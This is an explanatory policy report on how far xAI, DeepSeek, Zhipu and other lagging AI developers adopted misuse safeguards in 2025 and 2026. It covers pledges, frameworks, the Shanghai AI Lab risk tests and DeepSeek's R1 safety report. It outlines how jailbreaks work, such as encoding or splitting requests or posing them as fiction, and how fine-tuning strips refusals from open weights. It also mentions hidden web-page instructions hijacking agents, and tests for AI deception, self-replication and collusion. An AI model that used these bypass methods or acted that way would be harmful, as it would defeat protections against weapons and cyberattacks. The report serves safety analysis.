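# Whether lagging AI developers converged on misuse safeguards in 2025 and 2026

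## What are misuse safeguards, and which developers lagged at the start of 2025?

Misuse safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to stop people from using its models to cause serious harm. The harms in question involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The same abilities that let a model explain virology to a student or write good software can also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The developer of a highly capable model therefore has to decide what the model should refuse, who should get access to it, and how hard those refusals should be to get around.

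At the start of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were testing new models for dangerous capabilities and publishing results, and they had written policies on what they would do if the results were bad. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek were building models nearly as capable, but had published little or nothing of the kind. What xAI, DeepSeek and similar developers did over the next two years is a fair test of whether AI companies become safer when nobody forces them to.

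### The layers of protection

No safeguard works well enough alone, so developers use several and hope that an attacker who gets through one will fail at the next. Engineers call this defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review with advisers from 30 countries, compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes that rarely line up.

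Refusal training is the safeguard most users have encountered. After training a model on a huge body of text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they rate highly. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. People can still get around this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Attackers might put a request in code or break it into innocent-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues describe one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers. By developers' own figures, attackers given ten tries at a new model still succeeded about half the time in 2025, even after some improvement.

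A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model known as a classifier, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A prompt that tricks the model won't necessarily fool the filter. Anthropic added a filter for bioweapon-related answers in mid-2025. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that all models can be jailbroken, so there has to be a second line of defence. He also calls the filters highly robust against sophisticated attacks, though he is judging his own company's product. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers beat systems with several layers of defence by designing an attack for each layer.

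Account checks screen users rather than messages. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can ask customers who they are, limit the riskiest abilities to vetted customers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These checks can catch someone who spreads a dangerous project over fifty questions, none of which would trigger a filter. In early 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported finding hackers from more than 20 countries, some with government backing, using its Gemini model, mostly as a research assistant. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted in its newsletter that publicly available jailbreaks had failed against Gemini and that Google had closed accounts linked to misuse.

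A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This seems to work better against complicated harms, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of having removed everything. Removing material also makes the model less useful, and for cyberattacks the loss may be too great, because hackers and good programmers need much of the same knowledge. A related method, unlearning, tries to suppress the knowledge after the model has learned it.

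These safeguards all depend on control of the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on guarded servers. A thief who copied them could run the model without the filters or account checks.

### What remains once the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer can't recall it. This helps researchers study the model and lets small companies adapt it cheaply, but it also changes how effective each safeguard is.

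Filters and account checks are part of the developer's service, so people who download a model run it without them. The developer may still use them in its own app. Google could shut down accounts that misused Gemini, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies of a DeepSeek model.

Refusal training is part of the released weights, but anyone with moderate skill can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. Unlearning can be undone in much the same way, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. Removing data before training holds up best, because the model has no hidden knowledge to restore and an attacker has to supply the missing material. Even so, Bengio and colleagues judged that protections for open-weight models were, overall, still immature in late 2025.

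That leaves the decision about whether and when to publish a model's weights. This decision matters because several of the developers with the weakest safeguards, including DeepSeek, routinely publish theirs. By late 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a leading developer puts behind filters one spring can be available to download without filters by the next.

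### Where developers stood in early 2025

The nearest thing to a common standard was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to assess the risks of its most capable models, including before release. Each company must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it will keep its models below them. If it can't keep a model below the thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy that model. Each company also promises to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

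The commitments were voluntary, and companies could withhold commercially sensitive information. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report that four developers had agreed six months earlier to let the British government test models before release, but three had not yet done so. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report quoted above, welcomed the Seoul text but said that regulation would have to follow.

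Still, the deadline seems to have had some effect. METR, the American research non-profit that first proposed such frameworks in 2023, counted twelve a few weeks after the Paris summit. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. xAI's was still labelled a draft, and no Chinese company was on the list. The contents varied a good deal. Nine set capability thresholds, and only eight gave conditions for halting a release. The December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies, so no others had joined since the rush to publish around Paris.

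Four more companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined the Seoul commitments by the eve of the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. Twelve had frameworks, and IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR doesn't count as frameworks for severe risks from frontier models. METR's index page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining six as having published none: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi.

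DeepSeek isn't among the six because it never signed the Seoul commitments. It had joined a domestic Chinese pledge with sixteen other companies in December 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found much of the pledge's language close to Seoul's. The Chinese pledge gave more space to data security and open-source projects, while the Seoul text centred on red lines that a model should not cross.

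A month after signing, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning. OpenAI had tested o1 for help with CBRN weapons and rated the risk "medium". DeepSeek released R1 without a frontier risk report, so the public had no equivalent rating and could not tell whether R1 was more dangerous than o1. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that peer-reviewed findings on R1's safety appeared in the journal *Nature* in September, eight months after the release.

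A lagging developer is one that builds highly capable models but, at the start of 2025, either had no final public risk framework or had disclosed little testing for misuse. xAI qualifies because its framework was a draft. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax qualify, as does Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer absent from both of METR's lists. Mistral also qualifies, so the group includes developers from the United States, China and Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded the industry on safety more broadly, gave its three failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one from each region.

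The leaders also had gaps in early 2025, and their practices changed during the year. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool for long online research tasks, without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. The Center for AI Safety thought this appeared to break one of OpenAI's voluntary commitments. Anthropic did not yet have its bioweapon filters. Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections around new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the visible gap between leading and lagging developers in January 2025 was therefore in testing and paperwork, and the leaders then moved ahead on deployed protections as well. So a lagging developer that has since reached Anthropic's position of January 2025 has improved but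 hasn't necessarily caught up.

### Why this tests commercial incentives

Many people expect customers, reputation, liability and similar pressures to lead AI developers to make their systems safe, a view that might be called incentive-based optimism. This is plausible for many kinds of safety, since a business won't keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes its files. But few customers pay for protection against catastrophic misuse, because whether a model would help a stranger grow a pathogen doesn't affect the service they receive, and most of the people a pathogen would kill have no contract with the developer. The protection also costs money. Amodei puts Anthropic's bioweapon filters at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models, says that nothing obliges a company to keep such filters, and worries that competitors will drop them to save money. Anthropic has an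 interest in rivals bearing the same cost, but the reasoning holds regardless. Misuse safeguards are therefore about the least favourable case for incentive-based optimism, so if lagging developers built strong ones without pressure from any law or government, that would be real evidence for the view.

### Five levels of convergence

Convergence means that the gap between lagging and leading developers narrows. This can happen in anything from signed commitments to filters that defeat professional attackers, so it makes sense to judge convergence on five levels.

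| Level | What a developer has to show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A public promise to assess and limit severe risks | The promise may have no deadline, measure or penalty |
| Written framework | A document naming the dangerous capabilities it tests for, the thresholds and the response | The thresholds may be vague, or the company may ignore them |
| Published test results | Results for a particular model | The tests may be easy, or the report too thin to check |
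| Deployed safeguard | A protection running on the product that people use | It may cover one product and not another, or stop only clumsy attempts |
| Safeguard that holds under outside testing | Independent testers try to defeat the protection and mostly fail | Better attacks may come along later |

Even at companies that have written safety frameworks, there is a wide gap between the framework and real protection. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have reached only 54%.

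Suppose a developer called Larkspur signs an international pledge and publishes a framework that requires "enhanced safeguards" for any model that scores above a set mark on a biology exam. Its next model scores above the mark. Larkspur reports this openly, and also reports that the model refused 98% of a standard list of dangerous questions. It has now passed three levels, and all its statements are true. It then puts a filter on its chat app, which is a deployed safeguard of a sort, but releases the model's weights the same day, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

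An outside team then tests Larkspur's safeguards. The team might come from a government body that tests AI models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States or the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, or from an independent group such as Concordia AI in Beijing. The testers rewrite the dangerous questions as requests for help with a novel, and the chat app answers most of them. They then download the weights and fine-tune the model on a hundred examples of obedient answers, after which it no longer refuses anything on the original list. Larkspur has failed the last level both on its own app and on the downloaded copy, and fixing the filter would only help with the app.

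## What did Chinese AI companies promise, and did they follow through?

Most of China's important developers signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). DeepSeek signed it on 24 December 2024. The other signatories included the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and larger companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI did not sign. The pledge left out the duties most relevant to catastrophic misuse, and the signatories' later reports on what they had done did little to make up for that.

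### Who organised the pledge

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments and released them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The AIIA is a consortium of companies guided by the same ministry, and CAICT runs its secretariat.

The pledge was voluntary, but a company that signed it in December 2024 could reasonably have expected regulation to follow. Singer points out that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

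### The six commitments beside the Seoul text

Under Commitment I, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team, define "realistic" risk baselines and manage risk from development through deployment. It also promises to take appropriate safety measures when it open-sources a model. Under Commitment II, each company promises to have experts attack each model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it. Safety tests of large models are to prioritise understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.

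In Commitment III, companies promise to watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data, and to encrypt the data that users entrust to them. Commitment IV adds regular penetration tests of the hardware and software that run the models, and a plan for incidents. Under Commitment V, companies promise to tell the public how they govern safety, what their models can and can't do, and what risks the models may pose. Under Commitment VI, they promise research into newer applications such as robots and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, including research on bias and uncontrollable behaviour.

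Much of what the six commitments require is ordinary good practice for a software company. A developer could keep all of them without checking whether its model would help someone grow a pathogen, because the text does not explicitly mention misuse and lists only civilian fields for testing.

Both pledges are in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, and the table sets their main duties side by side.

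| Duty | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Throughout development and deployment |
| Red-team models | Internal and external testers look for severe and novel threats | Experts test before each release or update |
| Set limits | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | Baselines that each company defines for itself |
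| Act when a model crosses a limit | An explicit process and, in the extreme, no development or deployment | No specific duty |
| Publish | A safety framework by February 2025 | Governance measures, capabilities, limitations and risks, with no deadline |
| Protect open-source releases | No specific duty | Appropriate safety measures |

The most important differences concern limits and what happens when a model crosses them. A baseline could serve as a threshold if the company published it and used it to decide whether to release a model, but Commitment I requires neither. Companies that signed only the Chinese pledge also haven't promised to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

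The Seoul text doesn't name biological weapons or cyberattacks either. Each company is supposed to specify the dangers in its own framework, so it is a major omission that the Chinese version doesn't require companies to publish one.

Singer saw the shared wording as evidence of a surprising consensus among leading developers in both countries, and thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. That seems right for the passages on red-teaming and transparency. The duties on which the two texts converged rarely stop a launch. The Chinese text left out red lines, and Singer suggested that they might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it wasn't over-regulating AI.

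The leading developers have since moved some way towards the weaker version, which narrows the gap in promises but doesn't make anyone safer. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line.

### What the companies reported

CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety tests. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, but noted that the pledge was not enforceable (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

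The disclosures came out in July 2025. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the think tank CAICT, counts 43 examples of practices from 18 companies. They cover safety teams, risk management plans, baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

By January 2026 the pledge had 22 signatories. If none had withdrawn, at most five joined after the original seventeen, so at least thirteen of the originals disclosed something. That is a higher response rate than for the Seoul commitments, which called for a framework, and a framework takes far more work than an entry on a disclosure website.

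CAICT's summary of the disclosures contains very little about catastrophic misuse, and no test of whether a model would help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. But the summary condenses 43 entries into a few headings, so a company could have reported such a test under red-teaming.

The rest of CAICT's report makes that less likely, though. CAICT uses Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to illustrate how a company should set its basic limits. For frontier risks, its example is OpenAI's framework, which covers cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It credits three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with putting stronger protections around their most advanced models. CAICT had good reason to showcase Chinese work, so if one of the 18 companies had reported a serious test of whether its models could help make bioweapons, it would probably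 have appeared here. CAICT does mention AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, as an event whose probability is hard to calculate.

There is also little sign that anyone has checked the disclosures. CAICT treats testing as a future step that could establish whether the disclosures are true and whether the measures work. It has its own benchmark, and in February 2026 it added misuse in dangerous domains to the list of risks. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT has also tended to publish its results without company names, including those from its tests of coding models, so outsiders can't compare a company's disclosures with its models' scores.

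### The 2025 revision and the pledge on agents

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several other institutions presented a revised set of commitments, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that includes Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. It describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget.

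The revision barely changed the first five commitments. Commitment VI changed more and now includes a promise to study how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The revision also added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, public education and skills training.

That is the first explicit mention of misuse in the Chinese pledge, and it moves the text a little closer to the Seoul commitments. But the revision doesn't define either phrase, and it still has no thresholds, no duty to publish a framework and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. It also drops the earlier wording about uncontrollable behaviour in agents and robots.

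In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments under AIIA's leadership, this time on the safety of AI agents. People in China soon began to worry about agents as one called OpenClaw spread quickly. Government bodies warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make it leak data, that it could misinterpret what its user wanted, and that some of its plugins were malicious.

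These dangers mainly affect whoever runs the agent. A company could address all of them and still do nothing about users who want its model's help attacking someone else.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

The strongest public criticism of the Chinese record came from Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who had traced the origins of CnAISDA in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). In a later AI Frontiers article, they wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments in July 2025, and that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

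A published reply called the article highly misleading, arguing that the supposed second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, which was why no company had signed it yet. The reply added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round.

The documents mostly support the reply on DeepSeek. CnAISDA's members issued the July text in their own name, and it lists no company signatories. In the accompanying announcement, CAICT said it would next work with signatory companies on disclosure and testing. Singer and colleagues don't name any company that joined the second round. If companies had nothing to sign, DeepSeek's absence isn't evidence of its attitude to safety.

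The text is a full set of commitments with a new clause on misuse, so the reply goes too far in calling it a work plan. The reply also says DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures. That is plausible, because at least 13 of the original 17 signatories did, but CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies.

The charge about the Seoul commitments is more serious, and the reply does not address it. In December 2025, METR still listed all three Chinese signatories, Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI, as having no framework.

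One piece of contrary evidence is a table from November 2025, in which the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. But in its summer 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, the institute found that Z.ai had no published framework. The later finding agrees with METR's, and the table cites no document, so the November entry was probably a mistake or a generous reading of Z.ai's internal rules.

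Singer and colleagues were therefore right about Seoul at the time of writing. As of December 2026, there was still no known framework from Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI, though METR's check on MiniMax and 01.AI was a year old by then.

The wider group of AIIA signatories did no better. METR had found no framework from any of them, and the Future of Life Institute found none at Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2026. Neither company had signed the Seoul text, so neither had broken a promise, and the text did not require DeepSeek's 2026 policy. The detailed Chinese framework of 2025 came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

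### How often developers published test results

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only nine of those 31 models had results available at or before launch. For 813 models, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the count. Seven of the nine developers were original signatories of the AIIA pledge; Moonshot and StepFun were the exceptions.

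The figures don't prove that the companies broke their word, because the count starts about three years before the pledge and the companies may have tested their models in private. Commitment II requires them to test but not to publish the results. The count is harder to reconcile with Commitment V, in which companies promised to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. A general warning in a service agreement might satisfy that wording, but the public wouldn't learn from it whether a particular model could help with a weapon.

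## What does Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework require?

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab launched the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the same Shanghai conference as the Chinese industry pledge. The framework includes the thresholds that the pledge lacks. Under it, developers should tighten controls on a model when it shows early signs of enabling a catastrophe, and stop developing or deploying it when the danger becomes intolerable. These provisions are much closer to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks than to anything in the pledge, but no company has to follow them.

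### Where the idea came from

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the conference, describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models and as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks. Concordia AI is praising its own work, but METR's list of company frameworks has no Chinese entry that would contradict the claim to be first.

The main idea is the "45-degree law", which the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented at the 2024 conference. Under this law, an AI system's safety should improve at the same rate as its capability, so that progress stays near the 45-degree line on a graph of the two. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a red line to mark the region where capability far exceeds safety, and a yellow line before it as a warning. Its red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series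 of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and rule out systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

A model below the yellow line would need only basic tests, while one above it would need much stronger evidence of safety. The yellow line resembles American frameworks because Yang and colleagues meant it to extend policies such as Anthropic's.

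### From a threat to a zone

The framework sets out a procedure to help a developer decide when to stop. The developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the results, reduces the risk and assigns responsibility for these steps within the company. The project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the risks by the source of the threat into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Misuse threats come from malicious outsiders.

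The analysis then combines three factors, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a later companion document, define in some detail:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including who the users are, which rules apply and what oversight exists.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a terrorist, a careless operator or the model itself.
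- The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. Developers should look especially for bottleneck capabilities, whose presence or absence largely decides whether an attack can succeed.

The framework sets red lines at outcomes that nobody should accept and yellow lines at concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it routinely while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

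Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier, has a new model that is good at biology. It plans to offer the model through its chat app and keep the weights private. Larkspur has to prevent anyone from using the model to make and release a dangerous pathogen, so it works backwards from that outcome to a plausible route. Someone with a biology degree and hostile intentions (the threat source) has the equipment and a published protocol, but the cultures keep dying and the person can't tell why. The bottleneck capability is therefore diagnosing failed experiments. The deployment environment is a chat app open to anyone with an email address, so this person can use it.

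Larkspur gives the model laboratory protocols with planted mistakes, and the model spots the mistakes about as well as a specialist would. This crosses the yellow line because the scenario is now realistic, even though nobody has shown that the model could help the person complete a weapon. Larkspur could respond by checking customers' identities, filtering questions and answers about dangerous pathogens, and reserving laboratory help for hospitals and universities. These safeguards would make the model much harder for the hostile biologist to use without reducing its capabilities. Larkspur then repeats the analysis until the remaining risk is acceptable. If it finds that the filters fail and that the model can guide a novice through the whole process, the model is in the red zone and Larkspur cannot launch it.

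### The tests of July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the method to 18 models from other organisations (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), all available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen had open weights. The lab tested for seven risks: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

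To measure cyber offence, the lab gave the models capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a server and find hidden text. A harder test required the model to analyse a vulnerability and write a working exploit on its own. In biology, the lab asked models to find errors in laboratory protocols, because such help could remove a major technical barrier to making a weapon. It also tested the models' knowledge of and reasoning about hazardous biology and chemistry, and how often they refused inappropriate requests for such information.

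No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. On biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It said a stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

This is a cautious result, and it doesn't show that any of the models would help someone make a weapon. But the same kind of doubt led Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to add protections during 2025. If most of the 18 models belonged in the yellow zone, their developers should have been strengthening safeguards and controlling deployment. At least ten models were in doubt and only five of the 18 were closed, so at least five of those in doubt had open weights, which meant their developers had already given up control of deployment.

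The trend was also worrying. Newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

### The update of February 2026

Version 1.5 of the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests for newer models. It covers five risks: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not cover biological or chemical risks.

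| | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 18 | 13 |
| Latest release date for inclusion | 10 July 2025 | 31 January 2026 |
| Lagging developers included | DeepSeek, Mistral | xAI, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot |
| Tests for cyber offence | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for biological and chemical risks | Yes | No |

As a result, neither report has a biological or chemical result for xAI, Zhipu, MiniMax or Moonshot. The second report doesn't return to DeepSeek or Mistral either, so it can't show whether their models became safer or more dangerous after July 2025. Concordia AI tracks newer models in a separate monitoring index. Shanghai AI Lab had called for deeper work on biological and chemical risks, but its next report left them out.

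Liu and colleagues give the spread of strong open models as one reason for the update. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its usage in late 2025. The spread of these models is also a reason to repeat the biological tests.

The lab made its cyber tests harder by adding 17 complex scenarios to its benchmark of autonomous attacks, bringing it to 32 test environments. On the capture-the-flag challenges, models that reasoned better in general were also better at hacking. They solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They usually succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at changing course after an error.

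Those limits applied to models available in January 2026, and cyber abilities have since advanced quickly. One of the models tested was GLM-4.7 from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. By August, the company was withholding the weights of a successor because of the model's potential for misuse.

Version 1.5 also tested ways to reduce the risks. In one, an AI "red team" attacks a system while a "blue team" repairs it, over repeated rounds, which made the repairs more successful. Another used extra training, which reduced by up to 62% how far models shifted their opinions under manipulation. Simple safety reminders did little to stop agents from picking up unsafe habits as they gained new memories and tools. Only the first method bears much on misuse safeguards, and it protects systems that hackers might attack rather than stopping people from using a model to attack them.

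### Version 2.0 and the problem of open weights

Version 1.5 updated the tests, and the framework itself reached version 2.0 in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. For a model in the yellow zone, the recommended measures include identity checks on customers, restrictions on the inputs and outputs of the developer's service, and oversight of where and how people use the model. The developer should also have risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability.

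The yellow-zone measures don't cover downloaded copies of a model, which is a serious gap in a framework meant for developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the companion document, published in November 2026, to adapt version 2.0 to open-weight models.

The companion keeps the red and yellow lines but recommends that open-weight models count as crossing them at a lower capability level, because no filters or account checks reduce the risk and every kind of attacker has access. Most attackers couldn't remove the safeguards themselves, but one professional team can remove them and upload the result for everyone else to download.

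Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do after retraining its weights. They call such worst-case tests necessary before an open release. They also consider a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. For example, the same model is less dangerous if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

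A developer can release the full weights of a green-zone model only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone maliciously retrained it. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A red-zone model stays unreleased pending re-evaluation. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage.

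Larkspur's biology model was acceptable in the chat app only because of the identity checks and filters. Since neither would apply to a downloaded copy, Larkspur would have to withhold the weights, at least for now.

The companion has two weak points. It recommends judging the four factors together, with no separate test for each, so a developer that wants to publish has wide discretion to reach the answer it prefers. It also lets developers scale their effort to marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Under the companion, a model well below the best closed models needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

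Some version of this rule is sensible, because there is little point in restricting something that anyone can already download. But the best closed models have filters and account checks, so their dangerous abilities aren't freely available, and an open model could be well behind them and still give attackers something new. The rule would also be most lenient towards developers that trail in capability, including several that also trail in safeguards. Tse and colleagues recognise a related problem, that many small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable, and they ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

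### Who has to follow it?

The framework is not binding on anyone. It describes what other organisations should do, whereas OpenAI and xAI publish frameworks describing what they will do with their own models, so outsiders can accuse them of breaking their word. Shanghai AI Lab could report that most of 18 models might be in the yellow zone, but it could not make DeepSeek or Alibaba respond, and neither had promised to.

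The lab's state backing gives its proposals some weight. According to Concordia AI, one official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, cited the 45-degree law at the 2025 conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. This endorsement created no duty for companies.

Chinese companies didn't quickly follow the lab with frameworks of their own either. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) still listed none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The lab's document therefore doesn't count as convergence by any of the three, although it gave them a Chinese template to copy.

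Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua University lists the July 2025 technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025). The page describes the report as adopted by "international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name any. Among commercial developers, DeepSeek has reportedly used the framework's red lines, and Z.ai went further by co-writing the companion.

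Z.ai's contribution to the companion is the best evidence that the lab's ideas have reached a lagging developer. Three of the eight contributors are Z.ai employees, and they endorsed, under the company's name, the view that some models are too dangerous to release with open weights. But the companion makes recommendations to developers in general. It doesn't commit Z.ai to particular tests or thresholds for its next model, so it doesn't fulfil the company's promise in Seoul to publish its own framework.

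The companion probably didn't cause Z.ai's most notable act of restraint either, which was the staged release of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues cite the release as good practice because Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Z.ai announced that plan in August 2026, three months before the companion came out. Version 2.0 was already public and may have influenced the decision, but the companion seems to describe what Z.ai was already doing.

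## What did DeepSeek publish about the safety of its models?

DeepSeek published almost nothing about catastrophic risks until the last weeks of 2026. Its main earlier safety report, on R1, mostly measured how often the model gave unsafe answers, and DeepSeek reportedly kept a more serious evaluation private. In December 2026 it published a risk policy under which it might withhold the weights of its strongest models. That was a big step for a company known for open releases, but the policy's thresholds loosen whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

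### The safety report on R1

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in *Nature* eight months after releasing the model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated R1's "inherent" safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated R1's safety as superior when DeepSeek's external filter was switched on.

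Inherent safety comes from training. After teaching R1 to reason, DeepSeek used another round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. The filter is a separate system that combines keyword filtering with a review by an AI model, according to *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an online summary of the evaluation. DeepSeek published the instructions for that review in the paper's supplement, so anyone who runs R1 could build something similar.

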